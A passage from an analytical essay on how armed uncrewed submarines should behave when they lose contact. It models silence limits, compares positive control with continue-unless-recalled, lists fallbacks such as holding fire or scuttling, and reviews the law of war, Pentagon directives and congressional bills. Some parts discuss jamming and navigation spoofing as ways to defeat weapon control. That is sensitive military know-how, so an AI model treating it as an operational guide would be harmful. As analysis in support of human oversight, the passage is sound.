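None of these figures comes from a voyage that lasted weeks, so Jajcay's 31% is not an estimate of the chance that a submarine misses a daily contact. If it were, and misses were independent, a rule that ends the mission after three misses in a row would falsely abort about 47% of 30-day patrols.

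That calculation probably underestimates the chance that each contact succeeds. Jajcay's missions took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions, and his pilots needed an almost unbroken link throughout. The submarine needs only one short message every three days. It can also use much better radio equipment than a $500 drone, and it may be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest jammer when it listens.

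The calculation may underestimate how much misses cluster. In Ukraine, even brief jamming helped the enemy, because a drone that lost its link for a moment might crash. Brief jamming gains nothing against a submarine with a three-day silence limit, so an enemy who knows the limit has a reason to keep jamming for three days. The drone sorties lasted only minutes, so we can't use them to estimate how often an enemy would succeed in jamming for that long.

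A Starlink outage of two and a half hours has only about a one-in-ten chance of covering a given noon contact, and the submarine would still have two more chances to make contact before its authority lapsed. None of the Starlink outages would have aborted its mission. Under continue-unless-recalled, they would have mattered much more if commanders had needed to stop an attack during those hours.

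Jamming also silences the jamming side's own drones and radios. In Ukraine, Jajcay's team sometimes stayed on the ground for several hours while Ukrainian jammers were running. Navies would probably face the same problem during long voyages. A fleet passing through a strait also needs its radios, and may not be able to jam everything around it for three days. A navy could therefore choose a silence limit longer than its enemy can keep jamming.

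## Weighing outdated orders against aborted missions

A longer silence limit makes a patrol harder to stop by jamming, but it also gives an outdated order more time to do harm. The best limit depends on how quickly leaders are likely to change their minds, and on whether it would be worse to follow an outdated order or to abort a mission they still want. A small model with invented values can illustrate the trade-off.

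### The break-even point

Suppose the submarine received its last go signal *s* days ago, and define three quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the chance per day that leaders would withdraw the order.
- V is the value of one more day of a mission that they still want.
- L is the loss from one more day of a mission that they no longer want.

We assume for now that λ never changes and that the silence itself is not evidence either way. If λ is 1%, the probability that the order is still wanted is 99% after one day, about 98% after two, about 90% after ten and about 74% after 30. For small values of λ, the probability after s days is very close to e^(−λs).

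Call this probability *p*. Another day on patrol gains V with probability *p* and loses L with probability 1 − *p*, so continuing is worthwhile if

*p*V > (1 − *p*)L

Adding *p*L to both sides gives *p*(V + L) > L, and therefore

*p* > L / (V + L)

Replacing *p* with e^(−λs) and taking natural logarithms gives −λs > ln(L / (V + L)). Dividing by −λ reverses the inequality, which leaves

s < (1/λ) ln(1 + V/L)

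The right-hand side is the silence limit. With λ at 1% a day, it works out as follows:

| Loss from a stale day (L) | Chance of a stale order at which to stop | Silence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to V | 50% | 69 days |
| 10 times V | 9% | 9.5 days |
| 100 times V | 1% | 1 day |

Only the ratio of L to V matters, so a navy doesn't have to estimate either one separately. Its staff could ask how many days they would leave a strait unguarded to avoid one day of patrolling under a withdrawn order. If the answer is ten, L is ten times V.

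Positive control sets the silence limit to zero, so the craft needs a go signal at the moment it attacks, while continue-unless-recalled sets the limit to infinity, so the craft continues until a recall arrives. On a 30-day patrol, any limit above 30 days has the same effect as an infinite one. At 1% a day, the formula gives a limit that long whenever L is less than about 2.9 times V.

The formula compares one day with the next, so it suits a craft that can hold its fire, keep listening and resume if a go signal arrives. If stopping means a long voyage home, a false abort loses the rest of the mission, so the craft should wait longer before giving up. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) analyses the related problem of when a craft that may be defective should abandon its mission. It shows that a fixed threshold is not the best rule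 if the chance of a change depends on how long the current state has lasted. In wars, the chance of a change does seem to depend on that duration.

### Leaders change their minds in bursts

CSIS's *How Does It End?*, a 2022 commentary on the invasion of Ukraine, reports that 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended in less than 30 days and another 25% in less than a year. If the daily chance of a war ending was constant within each period, it was about 1% in the first month and about 0.12% for the rest of the first year. If L is ten times V, the silence limit would be 9.5 days in the first month of a war and about 77 days for the rest of that year.

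The chance of a war ending was uneven even within the first month, because the wars that ended by then lasted only eight days on average. λ also may not keep falling for as long as a war lasts. *Durations of wars* (2026), an analysis of wars from 1823 to 2003 on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, found fewer extremely long wars than a standard log-normal curve would predict.

The end of a war is also only a rough proxy for the withdrawal of an order, because a government may cancel a patrol mid-war to protect neutral shipping or test an offer of talks. The 0.12% figure is therefore probably too low for most attack orders, and the 77-day limit is probably too long.

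Withdrawals probably cluster around negotiations. According to CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, only 30% of wars between states end in victory for either side, and 66% of all wars end in some kind of compromise. If opening talks raised λ to 10% a day, the 9.5-day limit would fall to just under one day. Headquarters would have to send the submarine the new limit while the link still worked. Designers could let a signal shorten the limit but never lengthen it, so that a forged signal could cause only a false abort.

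CSIS also found that 40% of wars end without a formal agreement. The fighting may just fade, with no particular day on which anyone ashore would think to send a recall.

### What silence itself suggests

The formula treats silence as equally likely whether or not leaders still want the mission. Whether that is true depends partly on how commanders stop a mission.

Suppose a submarine is under positive control and its commanders end missions by withholding the go signal. λ is 1%, and the link works on 95% of days. Out of 1,000 such submarines, 10 will have had their orders withdrawn by the next contact, and all 10 will hear nothing. The other 990 will be sent the signal, but about 50 will miss it. So about 60 submarines will hear nothing, and the chance that any one of them has had its order withdrawn is 17%. If L is ten times V, a submarine should stop once that chance reaches 9%, so it should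 stop after the first missed contact instead of waiting 9.5 days.

Now suppose the commanders always send a recall as well. Of the 10 submarines whose orders are withdrawn, an average of 9.5 receive it. That leaves only 0.5 in every 1,000 silent with a stale order, so the chance that a silent submarine's order is stale falls back to 1%. Silence then indicates only that the link has failed, and the simple formula holds. A navy that routinely sends recalls can therefore set a longer silence limit than one that lets its missions lapse.

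Under a continue-unless-recalled rule, silence can be mildly reassuring. If headquarters sends only recalls and 95% of them get through, a day without a message lowers the chance that the order was withdrawn that day from 1% to about 0.05%. This holds only if the receiver works and nobody is jamming it.

Silence is also evidence of war, since contacts fail more often in wartime. Suppose contacts fail 5% of the time in peace and 50% of the time in war, and the chance that a war started just after the last contact was 1%. One missed contact raises that chance to 9%, and three raise it to 91% if the misses are independent. If a single outage caused all three, the second and third add little evidence.

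It is less clear what the submarine should do with this information. If its orders were to watch the strait, war makes the patrol more valuable. If its orders were to fire warning shots in a peacetime dispute, war has probably made them obsolete. If the headquarters has been destroyed, it can send neither a go signal nor a recall, so a practice of sending recalls won't help.

### Losses that nobody can price

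If a stale order might start a war, nobody can say whether L is a thousand or a million times V. But at λ = 1%, the silence limit is 2.4 hours for a ratio of a thousand and about nine seconds for a ratio of a million, so a submarine that makes contact once a day would need fresh permission just before it attacked in either case.

Errors in the ratio matter more in the middle of the range, where many naval missions probably lie. A ratio of 3 gives a limit of 29 days, while a ratio of 30 gives just over 3 days. Officers who want a long limit can easily find a ratio that justifies it, so political leaders should probably set the ratio.

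V can be as hard to estimate as L. A false abort might let an invasion fleet through the strait and lose the war. If both errors could be disastrous, the formula can show what a choice of limit implies about their relative severity, but leaders still have to judge which error is worse and by how much.

After 9.5 days of silence at λ = 1%, the chance that an order is stale is about 9%. If 24 submarines each depended on a separate decision, about two of them would be following stale orders on average. But they serve the same government and may depend on the same transmitter, so there is about a 9% chance that all 24 are wrong to continue, and otherwise all 24 are right.

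Both L and V may also grow faster than the number of craft, and it is hard to say which grows faster. A government might be able to apologize for one sinking during a ceasefire, but 24 submarines attacking at once would look like a decision to resume the war. If all 24 aborted together, every strait they were guarding would be open on the same day. Giving the submarines different silence limits would at least prevent one outage from ending every patrol at the same moment.

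### Three missions

The right setting varies enormously between missions. The ratios in this table are guesses, and λ is 1% throughout.

| Mission | Ratio of L to V | Silence limit | Default on a 30-day patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 0.1 | 240 days | Continue unless recalled |
| Attack on warships in a declared war | 10 | 9.5 days | Renewable go signals |
| Strike that could start a war | 1,000 | 2.4 hours | Go signal just before the attack |

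A surveillance craft that misses a ceasefire usually just collects information nobody needs, so it should carry on unless it is in waters where its discovery would cause a crisis. An uncrewed submarine found inside an enemy's harbour a week into a truce could be mistaken for preparation for an attack, and its L would be far more than a tenth of V.

An attack on warships in a declared war is the hardest of the three cases. The government has already accepted that its forces will sink enemy ships, so another sinking wouldn't start a new conflict, and a false abort may let the enemy fleet through. But a sinking after a ceasefire could kill a hundred or more sailors and restart the fighting. A limit of several days is a reasonable compromise early in the war. It could be longer once the war reaches a stalemate, but should drop to a day or less if talks begin.

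For a strike that could start a war, the case for positive control is strong. Before a war, leaders may change their minds by the hour, so λ is probably also well above 1%. A false abort does relatively little harm if they can still order the strike by another route. The main exception is a strike meant to answer a surprise attack on the headquarters itself. That attack could stop the go signal from being sent, and the mission would then abort in the case for which leaders most wanted it.

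### The decision, the target and the rules

So far, λ has covered only the political decision to carry out the mission. Two other things can go out of date while that decision stands.

An autonomous submarine's information about its target can become outdated during the mission. Its own side might capture an enemy frigate, which would keep the same hull and engine noise, or the frigate's crew might surrender after another attack. The *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that users should aim autonomous weapons only at things whose legal status is likely to remain stable, such as warships and military radars. By contrast, a civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. The ICRC adds that changes that invalidate the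 original legal assessment become more likely the longer an operation lasts and the larger its area.

The rules of engagement, a government's instructions on when and how its military may use force, can also change. Suppose the government still wants the submarine to attack warships, but on day 10 it agrees to a corridor for grain ships and forbids any attack within 20 miles of the corridor. A submarine that hasn't received the new rules could attack a warship inside the forbidden area.

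The submarine needs to check its orders, its target and its rules separately. A go signal shows that leaders still want the mission, but it is not evidence that the ship in front of the submarine is hostile. Good sonar can help identify the ship, but it cannot detect a ceasefire or a new rule. Headquarters could include the version number of the current rules in every go signal, and the submarine could hold its fire if its own copy was older.

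If any one of these changes would make an attack wrong, and the changes are independent, their daily rates add up. A 1% daily chance that leaders withdraw the order and a 2% daily chance that they change the rules in a way that matters add up to 3%, which cuts the 9.5-day limit to 3.2 days. A silence limit measured in days cannot protect against changes in the target's status, which may happen within minutes, so the submarine would need to check the target again just before firing.

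### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The law of war already covers facts that change after someone orders an attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would probably harm civilians out of proportion to its military value.

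This duty does not fully address the problem of stale orders, because it concerns the target and the people around it, not whether the government still wants the attack. A submarine that torpedoed an enemy warship three days into a ceasefire would break the ceasefire but would not clearly violate Article 57. One could argue that it would, because the treaty counts a target as a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and sinking a warship may offer none if the war is over. But the ICRC regards a warship's military character as fairly stable, so this argument is disputable.

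For fighting at sea, Article 57(4) of the treaty separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, but it does not spell out a duty to cancel an attack. The detailed duty to cancel applies more clearly if the submarine fires a missile at a port than if it torpedoes a warship in open water.

How the duty applies to a craft out of contact depends largely on when an attack begins. If it begins only when the submarine selects a ship, it lasts a few minutes at most, and commanders need to be able to stop it only during that time. The ICRC argues that an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, since the weapon then needs no further human intervention. On this view, if the submarine leaves port with its weapons active, the attack lasts for the whole patrol, and before it sails its commanders must consider every foreseeable change over the next 30 days. The ICRC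 acknowledges that opinions on this differ.

Another dispute is about the word "feasible". According to the ICRC, commanders must do everything feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. A navy could argue that recalling a submarine that cannot receive the order is not practically possible. The ICRC holds, however, that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed, and the navy chose a craft it might be unable to reach. The ICRC also holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, which would count against relying solely on a document like Devitt's advance control directive.

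That answer is persuasive where a navy had a real alternative. It is weaker where the only other way to guard the strait was a crewed submarine, which might also have missed the message. Its captain, though, could have noticed a change in the target.

The ICRC calls for weapons that users cannot monitor and deactivate in time to have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. A silence limit that cuts power to the torpedo tubes could meet part of this demand. But the cutoff depends only on how long the silence lasts, and the military purpose might disappear on the first day of a three-day limit.

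According to a post on the ICRC's law blog (ICRC 2018), Article 57(1), which requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations, covers functions such as navigation as well as attacks. Under this reading, a surveillance craft with no authority to attack would still have to avoid fishing boats, however long it had been out of contact.

Governments disagree about much of this, and how these rules apply to autonomous weapons remains partly unclear or disputed, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023). Some military lawyers read Article 57 as requiring a certain analysis, but not that a human perform it. On that reading, a sufficiently capable machine could decide to suspend an attack. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told a UN expert group in September 2026 that references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct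 human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an unofficial UN transcript. Australia has joined the protocol, so the treaty binds its navy, which is buying Ghost Sharks.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, known as the GGE on LAWS, leaves room for either default. It proposed that states ensure that lethal autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" contain self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms. The "and" would require a submarine to have both a working recall and a timer, while the "or" would allow either alone. A submarine with only a timer would not have to be reachable before the timer ran out, and one with only a recall could follow continue-unless-recalled with no time limit. The draft separately listed a mission's duration among the things states might restrict, but gave no maximum.

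The group adopted a revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, unofficial transcript). Russia said that states should choose their own methods of human control. In November, the review conference gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

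## What the craft may still do, and what current rules require

The submarine in the strait is simultaneously moving, watching passing ships, avoiding whatever is hunting it and waiting to attack. Its designers can decide separately what happens to each activity when the submarine hears nothing. For example, its authority to attack can lapse after a few days of silence while it keeps steering and listening, and eventually heads home.

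There is good reason to set a separate time limit for each task, because the losses differ so much. In the model above, a surveillance mission could run for 240 days without contact, but an attack on warships could run for only 9.5 days. A craft that did both under a single limit would either stop watching far too early or stay ready to fire for far too long.

### What should lapse, and in what order

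The craft's permission to move should never lapse, because a submarine that stopped steering could drift into a shipping lane or wash up on a foreign beach with its torpedoes aboard. The area it may move in can shrink, though. If the craft is in waters where its discovery would cause a crisis, it should leave them soon after losing contact.

Observation usually does little harm and can go on for weeks. Permission to attack needs the shortest time limit and must expire before permission to observe, or the submarine could fire at ships it was no longer allowed to track.

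Self-defence is a harder case. The craft can keep evading and releasing decoys throughout, because neither hurts anybody. Firing back is riskier. A patrol boat that approaches on day 15 may be attacking, or its crew may have come to look at a strange object during a ceasefire. A broad right of self-defence would also in effect restore the attack authority that had lapsed, because a submarine waiting in a strait will sooner or later meet a warship that points a sonar at it. Designers could let the craft shoot only at incoming weapons, such as torpedoes, and never at the vessel that launched them. It would then lose some fights that a crewed submarine might win, but nobody aboard would be killed.

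### Six fallback behaviours

Once an authority lapses, the submarine needs a fallback. It could hold fire, which a single message can reverse, or scuttle itself, which is irreversible.

| Fallback behaviour | What it costs | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Enemy ships can pass unharmed | Nothing, until an enemy ship sails past within range |
| Loiter | Energy, and more time exposed to searchers | The craft's position, if it stays in one place too long |
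| Seek contact | Time near the surface, perhaps away from its post | A raised antenna, or a radio signal if it transmits |
| Return | The rest of the mission | Its route home, and that jamming works |
| Disarm | The ability to resume the attack, if the change is permanent | Little that anyone can see from outside |
| Scuttle | The craft and everything on it | A wreck that an enemy might recover |

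Holding fire is the obvious first step because it keeps the craft in position in case the link comes back. Seeking contact makes sense next, but some methods are much riskier than others. The submarine can receive some low-frequency signals while submerged. To use a satellite link, it has to raise an antenna above the water, where radar may spot it, and if it transmits, an enemy can locate the signal. An enemy jamming the strait may be waiting for that. Moving away from the jammer first would be safer, though it won't help if the submarine's own receiver has failed.

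Returning home is predictable, so an enemy can exploit it. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone nearly intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which made it head home on autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's claim remains doubtful, but a submarine's designers should still assume that someone will try this. They could have the submarine check satellite positions against its own dead reckoning and the depth of the seabed.

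Capture is a risk at sea too. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines as the glider's support ship was about to recover it. China gave it back five days later. The glider was an unarmed research instrument, and the capture of an armed submarine would have been much more serious.

Disarming the craft limits what a captor gains and what a malfunctioning craft can do. Reversible disarming cuts power to the weapons until a valid go signal arrives. Permanent disarming might burn out a part of the firing circuit that only a dockyard can replace. The permanent method protects better against a software fault or a stolen key, but it means that a three-day radio outage ends the armed patrol.

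Scuttling on silence alone would be a terrible rule, since an enemy could then sink a whole fleet with a jammer. Scuttling is easier to defend when there are clear signs of capture, such as someone opening the hull. Even people with good reasons to scuttle may act on outdated information. In June 1919 the German admiral Ludwig von Reuter ordered his crews to sink the 74 ships that the Allies were holding at Scapa Flow in Scotland, and 52 sank. He expected the armistice to run out that day and the British to seize the fleet. The Allies had extended the deadline by two days, but accounts differ on whether he knew.

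### A 30-day schedule

These behaviours work best in sequence. Suppose the strait is four days from port, the submarine has energy for 30 days, and its last go signal arrives at noon on day 9.

| Noon on day | Days of silence | Authority that lapses | What the submarine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | None | Patrols with full authority |
| 12 | 3 | To attack | Holds fire, keeps watching, listens more often |
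| 16 | 7 | To stay in the strait | Moves one day's travel towards home and seeks contact |
| 23 | 14 | To wait for contact | Heads for port |
| 26 | 17 | None | Arrives with four days' energy left |

Authority to navigate lasts until the submarine is back in port, and a valid recall can end the patrol at any stage.

The sequence makes false aborts less harmful. Suppose a blown fuse ashore caused the silence and headquarters fixes it on day 14. The next go signal restores the authority to attack, and because the submarine is still in the strait, the strait has been unguarded for only two days. If the submarine had turned for home on day 12, it would have needed two days to get back after the signal, leaving the strait unguarded and unwatched for four days.

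If commanders had stopped sending go signals because of a ceasefire, the submarine could not attack after noon on day 12, but it would remain in the strait for four more days. Its presence might still break the terms of the truce. A navy that expected such terms could have the submarine leave on day 12 and accept the longer gap if it turned out that a fuse had caused the silence.

The energy limit has to override all of this. If the last go signal came on day 20, the schedule would let the submarine stay in the strait until day 27, but it would have to leave by day 26 to have enough energy to reach port.

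With a fixed schedule, headquarters also knows where to look. On day 18 the submarine should be in its waiting area, so the navy could send a ship or aircraft there to signal it at short range. An enemy who learned the schedule could wait there too, so the navy should change the waiting area between missions.

### The lost-contact rule of 2012

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, does not bind Australia, so it doesn't cover the Ghost Sharks, but it would apply to a similar American craft. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a lost-contact rule for *semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and communications failed or degraded, it was not to "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorized operator had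 not already chosen.

This rule did not cover *autonomous* weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. Most of those needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. When a semi-autonomous weapon lost contact, the rule only barred it from choosing new targets itself. It did not address outdated orders. If an operator had selected a particular enemy flotilla before the submarine sailed, the rule did not stop the submarine from attacking it on day 15, three days into a ceasefire.

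In 2017 the Department of Defense amended the directive, but it changed only titles and references.

### What replaced it in 2023

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the sentence on lost communications, but the rest of the text makes up for much of the omission. Under the 2023 rules, semi-autonomous systems are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which they work as autonomous weapons. A craft that chose its own targets whenever its link failed would have such a mode. The 2012 version also let designers seek senior approval for systems outside its ordinary rules, so the route to fielding such a craft is not new.

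Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. His description is mostly fair on this point, but the old sentence was easier to test, because a tester could cut the link and see whether the weapon picked a new target. Designers now have to infer the requirement from a definition and an exemption.

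The main surviving safeguard requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version had a similar rule but mentioned only time. It also required the weapon to "seek" further input, where the 2023 version requires it to "obtain" that input. The new verb is much stricter for a craft out of contact, because a submarine that sends a question and gets no reply has sought input but not obtained it. So a craft that is outside its limits and hears nothing has to stop, which is close to positive control.

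Within those limits, however, the directive lets commanders choose the default. A commander could set the time limit at 30 days and the area as the whole strait. Unless recalled, the submarine could then continue for a month and still comply. Another commander could set the limit at three days from the last go signal and would also comply. The directive does not limit how long a mission can continue without contact, and losing contact does not by itself revoke the mission.

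The rule also applies to "engagements", which the glossary does not define. Like "attack" in the law of war, the word could mean either the whole patrol or just the few minutes after the submarine selects a ship. The commander would have to set a time limit for the weeks of waiting only if it means the whole patrol, and that limit could be as long as the patrol.

### When silence counts as a failure

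The directive requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Its definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing and degraded communications, so a navy's designers must account for a lost link. The original 2012 definition already included degraded communications, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

But the 2023 definition adds that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets". That is reasonable for a military, since a weapon that never fires is useless. The directive therefore does not favour false aborts over stale orders as a matter of principle, and officials who review a design have to decide how much of each they will accept.

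The directive does not settle how to treat stale orders. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", but it does not specify when that intention is judged. Suppose the submarine sinks the frigate its commander chose on day 1, after the government agreed to a ceasefire on day 12. The engagement was intended if the commander's intention on day 1 counts, but the craft failed badly if the intention on the day of the attack counts. A revision could fix this by tying the term to the latest intentions of whoever holds lawful authority, although a craft out of contact would then need a time limit to have any chance of complying.

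### Self-defence, mines and waivers

The 2012 version exempted defensive weapons from senior review only if they defended crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend autonomous vessels, as long as the weapons fire at objects rather than people and an operator supervises them. The operator must be able to step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

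Nobody can do that for a submarine that has lost contact. A craft built to fire in its own defence while out of contact would therefore seem to need senior review, even if it could target only incoming torpedoes. This is sensible, because a mistaken shot in the strait could hit a neutral vessel and no operator could stop it.

The directive excludes mines and unarmed platforms. If an American submarine laid mines and then lost contact, the directive's limits on time and area would apply to the submarine's other weapons but not to the mines.

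The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill, that the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver and state how long it expects the waiver to last. Urgent needs are most likely in a war, which is also when links fail most often. Craft sent to sea without that review could therefore be the ones that spend the longest out of contact. Congress might not be notified until after a month-long patrol had ended.

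### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still urging the Pentagon to update its definitions. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to go by. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of altering the directive, so Congress might learn of a change before the public does.

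The delay is not very surprising. Breaking Defense reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, considered 90 days a tight deadline. Horowitz, who had left government by then, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum as a whole.

The memorandum gives no instructions for lost contact, but it requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct the submarine while it is silent, so the new directive will have to explain how a craft on a long patrol can meet that standard. It might treat a silence limit as corrective action that commanders take in advance, which would be a good outcome. It might instead require only that the craft be controllable most of the time.

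The disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, which Tan discusses, affects this choice. The 2012 lost-contact rule applied to one category of weapon and not the other, so a designer could escape it by describing the craft differently. A rule covering any armed, uncrewed craft would avoid that problem.

Senator Ruben Gallego also asked the Pentagon about the rewrite, including how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries might manipulate the weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). Blocking a recall is one of the simplest ways to do that, so a good answer would have to cover it.

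### Two proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bring the lost-contact rule back as law and extend it to autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones. If any uncrewed platform lost contact, its weapons could not choose and attack individual targets, groups or types of target that an authorized operator had not selected beforehand.

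The phrase about types of target could cause trouble because it can be read in two ways. Suppose an operator selects "enemy frigates" before the submarine sails. On a strict reading, the submarine still could not attack a particular frigate during silence, because nobody had selected that ship. On a looser reading, it could hunt any enemy frigate for a month without contact, and the rule would have little effect on a mission like the one in the strait. On either reading, the rule shares the weakness of the 2012 version, since a target that an operator selected in time remains open to attack however long the silence lasts. The bill also requires a time limit for engagements but leaves others to set its length. Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June, and it then went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

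That committee adopted different language in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it approved by 18 votes to nine, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements. Human operators must be able to supervise the weapons and intervene or stop them. The weapons must supply enough data for monitoring, keep records of how they selected targets, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The draft would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses.

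At Strategic Air Command, "fail-safe" meant that a bomber turned back when it heard nothing. In the Senate draft, it means that a weapon gives control back to a person, which requires a working link. If the rule required manual control at all times, it would rule out long submarine patrols. If it required manual control only when the link worked, a craft could comply and still continue unless recalled. Congress could remove the ambiguity by requiring each uncrewed weapon to have a stated default on silence and a stated silence limit.

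The repository might be the most useful part. Much of the argument in earlier sections rests on invented failure rates, because navies do not publish how often they lose contact with their craft or for how long. If the repository recorded every lost link, including harmless ones, officials could base silence limits on real outages.

The draft had to go through negotiations with the House before any of it could become law, and the June wording may well have changed along the way. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December 2026. The final bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". The section's title leaves out undersea craft, which are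 harder to reach. The bill takes effect only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### One command for uncrewed forces

Whatever the final rules are, someone has to use them to set a silence limit for each type of craft. Under the 2023 directive, the armed services design their own weapons and write the tactics for them, so two services could give similar craft opposite defaults.

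A new headquarters may change that. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, Hegseth said each service would also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

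The command does not exist yet. A memorandum of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a first working version. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but the memorandum suggests that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June, responsible for doctrine and operations.

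A single command could test defaults properly and apply the same standard across the services, but it could also spread a bad choice to all of them. The mission statement that Vincent quotes emphasizes building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and delivering "persistent combat power". A commander whose superiors measure success that way will probably notice false aborts more than stale orders, because every abandoned patrol reduces the combat power delivered, while most stale orders do no harm and go unnoticed.

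The existing directive offers some protection against that pressure. Combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in ways that match their design, testing and approval. If senior officials approved a submarine with a three-day silence limit, a commander who quietly extended it to 30 days would arguably break the directive. This protection applies only if the approval includes the limit, which the directive doesn't require.

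### Deactivation in international rules

The UN expert group's 2025 text joins remote deactivation and built-in mechanisms with "and/or", so it would allow most of the fallback behaviours described above. Scuttling is a form of self-destruction. Permanently disarming would count as self-neutralization, and cutting power to the torpedo tubes when a timer runs out would probably count as self-deactivation. Merely holding fire is less likely to qualify if the software that chooses targets could also resume firing.

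The Red Cross position is stricter because it also calls for a backup. The 30-day schedule would nearly meet it if a separate circuit cut the power on day 12 and the submarine permanently disarmed itself before heading home on day 23. However, neither step would depend on whether the attack still had a military purpose.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines contains something like a silence limit. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Governments agreed to it soon after the Russo-Japanese War, whose drifting mines kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the peace. The convention also forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target, but it sets no such limit for the vessel that fires them.

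## Which default gives political leaders more control

The Hague rule limits the harm a mine can do after its owners lose control of it. With an armed submarine, political leaders also want to start, change and stop the mission as they see fit. The two defaults differ in how leaders stop a mission or keep it going. Under both, the submarine sails only when someone orders it to, and changing its orders at sea takes a working link.

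### Stopping by doing nothing

Under positive control, leaders can stop a mission by doing nothing, whereas under continue-unless-recalled they must agree on a recall, send it and make sure it is received. Governments that cannot agree also do nothing. Suppose a cabinet of ten splits evenly over whether to keep guarding the strait. Under positive control, nobody authorizes the next go signal, and the submarine's authority to attack lapses within three days. Under continue-unless-recalled, the submarine keeps hunting. The default therefore determines which side has to persuade the other. It seems right to put that burden on those who want to go on using force, because a sinking cannot be undone.

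But leaders may also decide to continue a mission, and under positive control an enemy with a good jammer can block that decision. Suppose the ministers vote nine to one to hold the strait, parliament backs them, and the hostile fleet jams the link for three days. The submarine then holds its fire. A foreign admiral has overridden the lawful government's decision, so political leaders have lost control. This also weakens the government in negotiations, since a threat carries little weight if the other side can prevent it from being carried out.

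Losing the power to stop a submarine usually takes more control from leaders than losing the power to keep it fighting. A government that wants to keep fighting can often use crewed ships, aircraft or a stronger transmitter, but one that wants to stop and cannot reach its submarine has almost no option except to find and sink it. If the submarine is the only thing guarding the strait, though, leaders could reasonably conclude that jamming is the bigger threat to their control.

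Four situations separate the defaults further:

| Situation | Positive control | Continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|
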